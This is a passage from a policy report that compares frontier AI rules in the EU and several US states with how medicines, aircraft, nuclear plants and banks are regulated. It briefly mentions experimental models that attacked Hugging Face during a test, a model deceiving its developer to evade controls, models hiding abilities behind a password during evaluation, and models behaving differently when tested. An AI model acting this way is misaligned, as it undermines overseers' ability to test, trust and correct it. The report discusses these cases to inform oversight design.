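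The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a model goes on sale. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This leaves a gap for cases like the Hugging Face attack, where Lau and colleagues report that one of the two models was an internal prototype. The duty to assess systemic risk covers risks from a model's development, but the AI Office could ask about them only once the model was on sale.

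The European procedure is also much slower than the American letter of 12 June, which took effect the same evening. The delay gives a company time to correct mistakes in the Commission's case, but it would be a drawback if a model were already helping attackers. When Anthropic disclosed Mythos in April, the Commission relied on the cybersecurity duties that model makers already had and supported a staged release, according to the newsletter techieray. The Commission could not yet fine Anthropic under the Act's rules for these models.

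### California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed a comparable law, so the binding American rules on frontier models come mainly from states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

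SB 53 also applies to models that a company has not released. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The Office would learn how the company judges the risk, but it has no right to test the model. Mackenzie Arnold of the research group LawAI thinks voluntary reports have not been enough, and so wants governments to see more of how companies use models internally and to be able to investigate serious incidents.

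The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test, so OpenAI could argue that these provisions did not require it to report the attack.

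New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The act applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

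The Act also creates an office for AI oversight within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. This is closer to a specialised AI regulator than anything in California, where an emergency agency receives the reports and the attorney general enforces the law. The office can write further rules and will publish yearly reports. The department has long experience examining companies' accounts and controls, but not testing AI models.

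New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. As a result, the new office can punish a company for failing to publish a framework or report an incident, but it cannot refuse permission for a release.

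Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits could address the main weakness of the other two laws, under which regulators rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. Their effect will depend on how independent the auditors are and how much the companies show them.

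The fines under these laws are small for the companies concerned. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in less than eleven minutes. The reporting duties probably matter more, because a false or missing report is a specific violation that an attorney general can try to prove in court and an employee can disclose. Congress could override state laws. A draft federal bill would have done so, but most Democrats found the provision too broad.

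### Who can examine the business?

The two institutes see models and any other information a company chooses to share. They cannot demand documents such as the contract that fixed a release date or the emails in which managers discussed a test result. The AI Office can ask for internal documents, but only to check compliance with the AI Act. Other parts of the European Commission enforce competition law and the Digital Markets Act, and can investigate a company's dealings with rivals and business customers.

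In the United States, the FTC can require companies to explain how they earn money, as it did with chatbot makers in 2025, and it can sue over unfair or deceptive conduct. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can demand documents and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law. However, these bodies usually have no right to test a model before release.

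Authorities with powers over business conduct can also make conflicting demands, and one could penalise a safeguard that another requires. In July 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that designing chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs could break the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC suggested that complying with Colorado's law against discrimination by AI might expose a company to federal liability.

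American securities law requires a company to describe its finances and risks before it sells shares to the public. These disclosures have provided some of the most useful information about AI companies' incentives. Anthropic's prospectus therefore disclosed its computing contracts, its dependence on a few customers and its delay in training a powerful model. The law protects investors, so it covers safety only where safety could affect the value of their shares.

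## How do regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants decide what may operate?

No law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union makes AI companies get a regulator's approval before they sell a general-purpose model. In the United States, by contrast, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A new type of airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company has to show that its product is safe enough, so the regulator does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

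Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched systematically for US agencies that could offer lessons for regulating AI. They scored agencies on how many restrictions they impose, what share of their staff hold doctorates, how heavily they fine large companies, and how often their rules mention risk assessment and uncertainty. The FDA, FAA and NRC all scored in the top 5%, though the Environmental Protection Agency came first. The ranking identifies cases worth studying but does not show that these agencies work well. The NRC scored only in the 48th percentile for fines, but it needs them less because it can stop a plant worth billions of dollars from opening.

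### How the FDA became a gatekeeper

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for infections such as strep throat, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a few simple tests on animals would have revealed the danger, but no law required them.

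The FDA had the legal power to seize the medicine only because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency could not have seized it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they and local officials recovered 234 of the 240 gallons.

A bill to strengthen the law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history *Part II*. It passed in 1938 and required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug, as Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago*. Officials could gain time by asking for more data.

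Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries prescribed for morning sickness, because she found the company's safety data incomplete. She held to this despite growing pressure. In 1961 reports began to link the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually numbered more than 10,000 worldwide. Companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors to try on patients, and about 20,000 people in the United States took thalidomide this way, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

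Congress closed these gaps in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies. A drug no longer gained approval simply because the FDA had not responded, and companies had to report harmful effects that appeared later. Government contractors also re-examined drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, as the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) recounts. By 1984 the FDA had ruled about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

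### From the first trial to the pharmacy

The FDA gets involved long before a drug goes on sale. A company that wants to test a drug on people must first send the agency its animal studies, manufacturing details and trial plan. The agency has 30 days to review them and can stop the trial if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. Human trials then go through three main phases, for which the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, gives typical figures:

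| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that go further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about safety and plan phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps and find less common side effects | 25% to 30% |

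On these figures, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. The company then submits all its studies, including any that went badly. Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists at the FDA each review their part, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or hidden data. The agency normally decides within 6 to 10 months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* notes that the agency also checks the label and the factory's methods.

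The FDA considers a drug "safe" if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. It can therefore approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would not accept in a headache pill.

Even a large trial can miss a rare danger. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that it will not appear among 3,000 people who take the drug. The FDA therefore collects reports from doctors and companies after approval and searches health records for patterns. But the agency has less influence over a drug by then. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

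### Why companies produce the evidence

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, concludes in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA has the most power just before a drug reaches the market, when the company needs the agency's approval to sell it. The report also credits the FDA with making companies find out how their own drugs work, which they had little reason to do before.

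Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion from a drug and a decisive trial costs $150 million. If it cannot sell the drug without the trial, the trial is worth running whenever the chance of success is above 15%. If it could sell the drug anyway, the trial would cost $150 million and might produce bad results. The approval rule makes gathering evidence profitable, and the regulator does not need to know the company's finances. The penalty for failing also grows with the product's value, whereas California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is the same whether an AI model earns $10 million or $10 billion.

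However, a company that needs good results has a reason to hide bad ones. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 antidepressant studies registered with the FDA with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA judged about half of the studies positive, but 94% of the published ones looked positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought the drugs worked better than they did. An AI regulator that saw only the tests a company chose to publish could make the same mistake.

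For decades the FDA usually wanted two convincing trials before approving a drug. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of seeming to work in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of seeming to work in both of two independent trials. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one trial would normally be enough, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). They argued that repeating a badly designed trial gives false assurance, and that a single decisive trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. The European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* reports that Deva Puranam, an industry adviser, replied that the FDA could now mistake a fluke for a breakthrough.

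The FDA's one-trial policy is a smaller change than it sounds, because about 60% of new kinds of drug approved in the previous five years had relied on a single study. Kaplan (2026) also found, in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, that one study per approval had been the most common number since 2017. But the consultant Steven Grossman said in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* that the FDA now has to explain why it wants a second trial, where companies once had to explain why one was enough.

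### The drug lag

In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful drugs reached British patients years before American ones, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and found that fewer than half that number did. He also found little sign that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market. By his estimate, the law cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

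Peltzman's method attributed the whole shortfall to the law, but the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell outside the United States. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but further in the United States. That suggests regulation caused part of the decline. The FDA also reviewed older drugs and ruled nearly a third of them ineffective, which weakens Peltzman's second finding.

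The delay in reviewing drugs has since mostly disappeared. Before 1992 the FDA took an average of 21 to 29 months to decide. A law passed that year let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the average is now about 10 months, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) found that the FDA had become faster than its European and Canadian counterparts. Of the new medicines that both the United States and Europe approved, about 64% were approved first in the United States.

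In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from faster drug reviews and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs that later proved dangerous. These estimates support the criticism that approval had been too slow. Much of the delay was avoidable, because it came from having too few reviewers. Most of the remaining delay is the time that trials take, and shortening trials means accepting less evidence.

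### Medicines and AI models

AI Now calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and does not say whether the United States should create a new AI agency. It thinks FDA-style approval would suit a particular use of AI better than a general-purpose model. A regulator can check whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours, but cannot list everything people will do with ChatGPT. For the underlying models, AI Now recommends requiring companies to document them, including their training data, and suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

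This division works well for a medical or hiring program, but less well for the gravest dangers. If a model can help build a weapon or break into computers, so can every product built on it, and checking those products one by one would miss their common cause, the model itself.

The biggest difference from AI is that these regulators have agreed tests. The FDA and a company settle in advance what a trial will measure, such as survival after five years. When that would take too long, they may use a surrogate endpoint, such as whether a tumour shrinks, which is quicker to measure and is supposed to predict the real outcome. Nearly all tests of AI models are surrogates, because they measure what a model does in a laboratory and officials have to infer what it will do among a billion users. Surrogates can mislead even in medicine. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed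 irregular heartbeats, until a large trial found that two of these drugs made patients more likely to die.

As Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison with pills suggests, a model can also change after approval in ways that a drug cannot. Unlike a drug, whose chemistry does not depend on whether anyone is testing it, a model can behave well in a test and differently in use.

Benefits are hard to compare too. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its effect on a particular disease. AI Now criticizes AI policy for concentrating on harm and neglecting whether the products work. Officials could measure whether a coding model writes good software, but they would struggle to weigh that against a small chance that it helps a terrorist. The people who benefit from a medicine usually also bear its side effects, but as AI Now points out, banks, employers and police forces often use AI on other people, who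 may not know about it.

Doctors and insurers provide a second check on medicines, because they can decline to prescribe or pay for an approved drug that they distrust. Most people use chatbots without any similar intermediary.

American law would create further obstacles. Companies might argue that rules on what a chatbot says violate the First Amendment. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges also no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The AI Now Institute therefore advises Congress to spell out a new agency's powers, including the power to interpret its own statute.

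Still, the FDA addresses harm before release by requiring companies to get its permission to begin human trials, years before they have anything to sell. An AI law could likewise require permission for dangerous experiments, such as testing a model's hacking skills on a system connected to the internet.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

The FAA judges designs against rules that engineers have built up over decades. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI on the FAA's model, describes its process, called type certification:

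1. The manufacturer discusses its design with the FAA and applies for a certificate.
2. The two sides settle the certification basis, a list of everything the aircraft must be able to do.
3. They agree on a plan that says which test or analysis will prove each item.
4. The manufacturer carries out the plan with prototypes on the ground and in the air.
5. The FAA checks the results and, if it is satisfied, certifies the design.

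Requirements for aircraft can be very exact. If an engine fails during take-off, a two-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. If a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions. It set 32 for the Airbus A380, including one on the stairs between the plane's two passenger decks.

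The FAA certifies an aircraft's design, approves the factory that builds it, and certifies each finished aircraft separately. It can later order repairs or ground the fleet.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA delegates some of this checking to manufacturers' own employees, who decide on its behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50. The FAA delegates because these employees know the aircraft best and because it lacks the staff to replace them. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

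In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

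The Democratic majority of the House transportation committee concluded in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that competition with Airbus had led Boeing to put cost and schedule ahead of safety. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, which gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and training.

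In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they felt undue pressure. In Bovens's terms, these employees belonged to both the actor and the forum.

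Besides the problems with delegation, the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions at Boeing's request. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, yet the agency let the planes keep flying. The 737 MAX had officially met the FAA's requirements, but it was not safe. The FAA had approved it as a new version of a design from the 1960s, which let officials concentrate on what had changed, an approach that works only if the company describes the changes fully.

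*Certified Safe* praises the FAA because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the deaths on two 737 MAX flights because they crashed abroad, although the FAA had certified the plane. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, but that accident did not result from a faulty aircraft certificate.

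Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who act for it and give them an adviser at the agency. It may not delegate decisions about certain new safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose details of systems like MCAS, and supervisors who pressure the authorised employees face penalties. The act also ended FAA staff bonuses tied to meeting a manufacturer's schedule.

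In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The 2020 act had changed who signs the certification papers, but a group of experts set up under it reported the next month that Boeing's employees still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

An AI regulator would be under even more pressure to delegate, because AI companies employ most of the people who understand the newest models. In September 2026 the FDA launched a pilot of a related arrangement, which pairs drug makers with research institutions to bring medicines into human testing sooner, as Wu (2026) reports in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*. Under the proposal, an institution would both help a company write its trial plan and review that plan, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite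 drug development*. The institution's reviewers may find it hard to criticise a trial they helped to design.

### A certificate for AI models

*Certified Safe* adapts type certification to AI with a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. Its process would apply to any model whose maker planned to train it with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the threshold that California later adopted. No model had reached that level when the proposal appeared, but several have since.

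Before training a model, the company would apply for permission. It would describe the model and its data, give a timetable, and explain how it would keep the model safe and its data centres secure. It would also predict how capable the model would be at several points during training. The company would have a reason to predict accurately, because it would have to pay for unnecessary security if it overestimated the model, and the regulator could pause training if the model did better than predicted.

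While the model was training, the company and the regulator would write the certification basis and agree on tests for each item. The company would then run the tests, and the regulator would check the results and decide where the model could be used. Certificates would distinguish public release from use inside the company. This would address some of the dangers that rules on sales miss, including those from experimental models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But *Certified Safe* admits that a company could secretly copy a model and let its own engineers use it, and that regulators might depend on a whistleblower to find out.

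The certification basis is the weakest part. The FAA can require a climb of 1.2% because engineers know what happens to aircraft that climb more slowly. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a model may deceive its users, or a list of every way it could cause a disaster. *Certified Safe* calls this gap perhaps the most serious threat to its own scheme. Even a complete list might not be enough, because separate safeguards can each pass their tests and still fail together. A company could also submit a model that hides some of its abilities unless the user enters a password, so the regulator would have to make sure that the model showed all its abilities during testing.

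Speed has become a bigger problem since 2024. *Certified Safe* assumed that a company would release a new generation of models every one or two years. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than three months after GPT-6. If a review took as long as the FDA's, officials would still have been examining GPT-6 when GPT-6.2 was ready. The regulator could approve small updates more quickly, as the FAA does for new versions of an aircraft, but the 737 MAX shows the danger of letting the company decide what counts as small.

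Parts of the scheme would be useful even without a complete certificate. Companies could predict a model's abilities before training it, agree with officials in advance on which tests matter, and explain any unexpected results. Officials would then learn which tests predict trouble before anyone relied on those tests to approve a model.

### Nuclear power: separating promotion from safety

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage a private nuclear industry and also protect the public from it. By the early 1970s critics argued that it could not do both. Hearings in 1972 on the emergency systems that cool an overheating reactor revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted the systems would work as well as the commission claimed.

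Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Its research and promotion work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and the NRC took over safety. Critics of nuclear power wanted this split, and so did President Nixon, who hoped that an agency with a single task would license plants faster during the oil crisis.

The FAA also had to both regulate and promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed most of its mandate to promote the industry after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. More than twenty years later, the committee that investigated the 737 MAX still found the agency too close to Boeing. Removing the duty to promote an industry gives officials one less reason to go easy on it, but does not stop them from relying on the industry's knowledge or sharing its outlook.

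None of the three main AI bodies keeps safety work separate from promoting AI. CAISI and the EU's AI Office each do both, and the UK institute belongs to a department that promotes AI. This conflict matters less while an institute only gives advice, but it would be serious in an agency that could block a release.

### Did licensing stop nuclear construction?

A company that wants to build a reactor submits a detailed safety analysis, which staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an independent committee of experts examine. The NRC also assesses the environmental effects and holds hearings. Traditionally the company needed one permit to build the plant and a second licence to run it, so it could spend billions of dollars before learning whether it would be allowed to operate the reactor. Since 1989 it has been able to get approval for a standard design and then a combined licence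 to build and operate. That licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass.

Critics say this process has nearly killed the industry. The NRC opened in 1975, and the first reactor to go from application to producing power under it was Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work to get its first design certified. Critics also object to the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", because it has no clear stopping point. If a plant becomes cheaper to run, regulators can argue that its owner can afford more protection.

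Safety regulation does not fully explain why reactors became expensive and utilities cancelled them. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, including some ordered before the NRC existed. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made long projects expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), found that indirect costs such as supervising workers made up more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of the buildings that contain reactors. But safety rules can also raise indirect costs, because a change in the rules during construction can leave workers idle or force them to redo a job.

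More recent cases also suggest that approval is only one obstacle to building reactors. Vogtle's two new reactors were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, and most of the overrun came after the NRC licensed them. NuScale got its certificate in January 2023, but its first American project collapsed that November because too few utilities wanted to buy the power at the price offered.

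Politicians of both parties have nevertheless concluded that the NRC was too slow. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for advanced reactors and told the NRC to add efficiency to its mission, so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. He dismissed one of its commissioners the next month. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, well ahead of the original schedule. Faster decisions could come from better management or from weaker scrutiny, and it will take years of operation to tell which.

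A single accident with frontier AI, as with nuclear power, could harm very many people who never bought the product. Large data centres, like reactors, are also expensive and hard to hide, so regulators could feasibly require companies to get permission before construction or training. But unlike a reactor, a trained model can be copied by a thief in hours, so an AI licence would have to cover security from the start of training.

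The NRC has also stated publicly how much risk is acceptable, which AI regulators have not. Under the goals it adopted in 1986, the risk that a reactor accident quickly kills someone living nearby should be no more than 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. *Certified Safe* suggests that an AI regulator could manage without such figures by requiring companies to keep risk below some unacceptable level and then reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The dispute over radiation shows the drawback of this approach. Without an agreed point at which a model is safe enough, nothing would stop a cautious regulator from asking for more and more tests, or a company from claiming that it had done enough.

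## How do inspectors, auditors and accident investigators oversee other industries?

A bank needs permission to open, but it can then change its investments within a day, so governments keep checking it for as long as it operates. If AI companies resemble banks, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, they need similar checking. In other industries, private auditors or industry-funded bodies do much of the checking, and independent investigators work out what went wrong after an accident.

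### How bank rules shape a business model

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and puts the money into loans and investments that may take decades to pay off. If too many customers want their money at once, the bank has to sell investments, perhaps at a loss. A bank's failure can frighten other banks' customers, and governments often step in to protect depositors. The owners keep the profits of a risky strategy but bear only part of the losses, much like the imaginary AI company that could lose at most $10 billion in a $50 billion accident.

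Capital rules deal with this problem. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans using $92 from depositors and $8 from its owners. The $8 is its capital, and the loans can lose that much before depositors are in danger. How much capital a bank needs depends on how it does business. In a simplified version of the international rules, it needs $8 for every $100 it lends to an ordinary company but only $4 for every $100 of safe mortgages. The regulator allows the riskier loan, but the owners must put more of their own money at stake.

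British authorities can also limit a line of business. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can restrict the proportion of risky mortgages that banks take on, as Davies and Smakman explain in *New rules?* (2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute. After the financial crisis of 2007–8, Britain made large banks separate their services for households and businesses from their investment banking.

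A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive several bad events at once, such as a recession, a fall in house prices and a jump in interest rates. In the United States, a large bank's result helps determine how much capital it must hold, so a fragile strategy costs the owners money before anything goes wrong.

A similar rule could make AI companies hold capital in proportion to the harm their models might do, which would discourage risky early releases much as compulsory insurance would. But bank regulators have decades of figures on how many mortgages go unpaid, and nobody has comparable figures for AI disasters, so officials would largely be guessing how much capital to require.

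### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises many of the country's banks and monitors the large ones all year, usually with several formal examinations. According to its *Supervisory Developments*, examiners record a minor shortcoming as an "observation". For a more serious fault they issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the bank must fix it urgently. They can then lower the bank's rating or begin an enforcement action. The findings and ratings are confidential, so depositors cannot use them to decide where to keep their money.

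Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover fully, and it invested much of the money in long-term securities that would lose value if interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that the bank's business model had contributed to this concentration of customers and uninsured deposits.

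Supervisors saw much of the danger. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review and a longer chapter, the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, give the sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings about the bank's ability to raise cash in a crisis. |
| May 2022 | They issue three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit. |
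| July 2022 | The bank starts to fail its own stress test for withdrawals. |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank for the first time since at least 2017, but still call its ability to raise cash satisfactory. The test shows a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. |
| October 2022 | The bank changes the test's assumptions, which cuts the cash it needs on paper by about $13 billion. |
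| November 2022 | Supervisors issue a formal finding on interest rates, having noticed weaknesses since 2020. |
| 8–10 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdraw more than $40 billion the next day, and California closes the bank the day after. |

By its own account, the Fed had issued 54 formal findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Officials spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement but never delivered it. The government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including the uninsured ones, to stop the panic from spreading.

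Supervisors could also see that executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk. In 2022 the executives removed protection against rising interest rates because it limited profits. When the bank broke its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk, it changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their money, which lowered the reported risk but not the real risk. An AI developer that writes its own safety tests could likewise change a test that its model had failed. Supervisors got the facts they needed from the bank's accounts, but they still had to be willing to act on them.

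According to the 2023 review, the delay arose partly because supervisors wanted consensus, kept collecting evidence, and were reluctant to downgrade a profitable bank that colleagues had rated satisfactory a few months earlier. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also blamed the Fed's response to a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and a policy change that put more of the burden of proof on supervisors.

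Unlike the first review, a second one found that the 2018 changes were not to blame, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, hired the consultancy Starling to carry it out. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that staff had done the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope. In September 2026 Bowman announced that supervisors had known, or should have known, about the main weaknesses by March 2022. They held back because of a "culture of risk aversion", in which doing nothing seemed safer than making a mistake, and because it was unclear who had authority to decide.

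Both reviews have a weakness. Fed staff wrote the first one about their own institution. Senators objected to the second in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), pointing out that Starling had ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the relaxed rules, and that Bowman had voted for them. The Fed had not released Starling's full report when Bowman announced its findings, so outsiders could not check how it cleared the 2018 changes of blame. But both reviews found that supervisors had enough information months before the collapse and acted too slowly.

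Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) offers a different explanation, that supervisors were "plenty assertive" but focused more on procedures and paperwork than on the risks that sank the bank. The Fed has since moved towards this view. In November 2025 it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, and Bowman reportedly planned to cut the supervision staff by about 30% (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams*, 2025). In 2026 the Fed reviewed all its open safety findings and closed or downgraded some of them. It also changed its definition of a "well-managed" bank, which raised the number of large banks that qualify. Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 review, cast the only vote against that change (American Banker, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*).

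A shorter list of findings might help examiners notice the serious ones, and examiners can now raise concerns directly with senior officials through a new monthly report. But a smaller staff may miss more problems. The number of findings can't show which effect is larger, because it falls in both cases.

Congress tried to prevent this kind of delay in 1991 with a law that requires regulators to take set steps once a bank's capital falls below certain levels. The law did not help with SVB, whose official capital looked healthy because accounting rules let banks ignore losses on securities they intend to keep. At the end of 2022 those losses were about $15 billion, nearly as much as the shareholders' stake of about $16 billion. An AI law could similarly require a pause after a particular test result, so that the pause would not depend on an official's willingness to order it, but this would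 not help if the test missed the danger.

### When the audited company pays

Governments often let companies hire private auditors because public inspectors are scarce. The company chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so an honest auditor may lose customers to a lenient one.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. The researchers worked with the state's regulator on 473 factories for two years. They randomly assigned about half the factories to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

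Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

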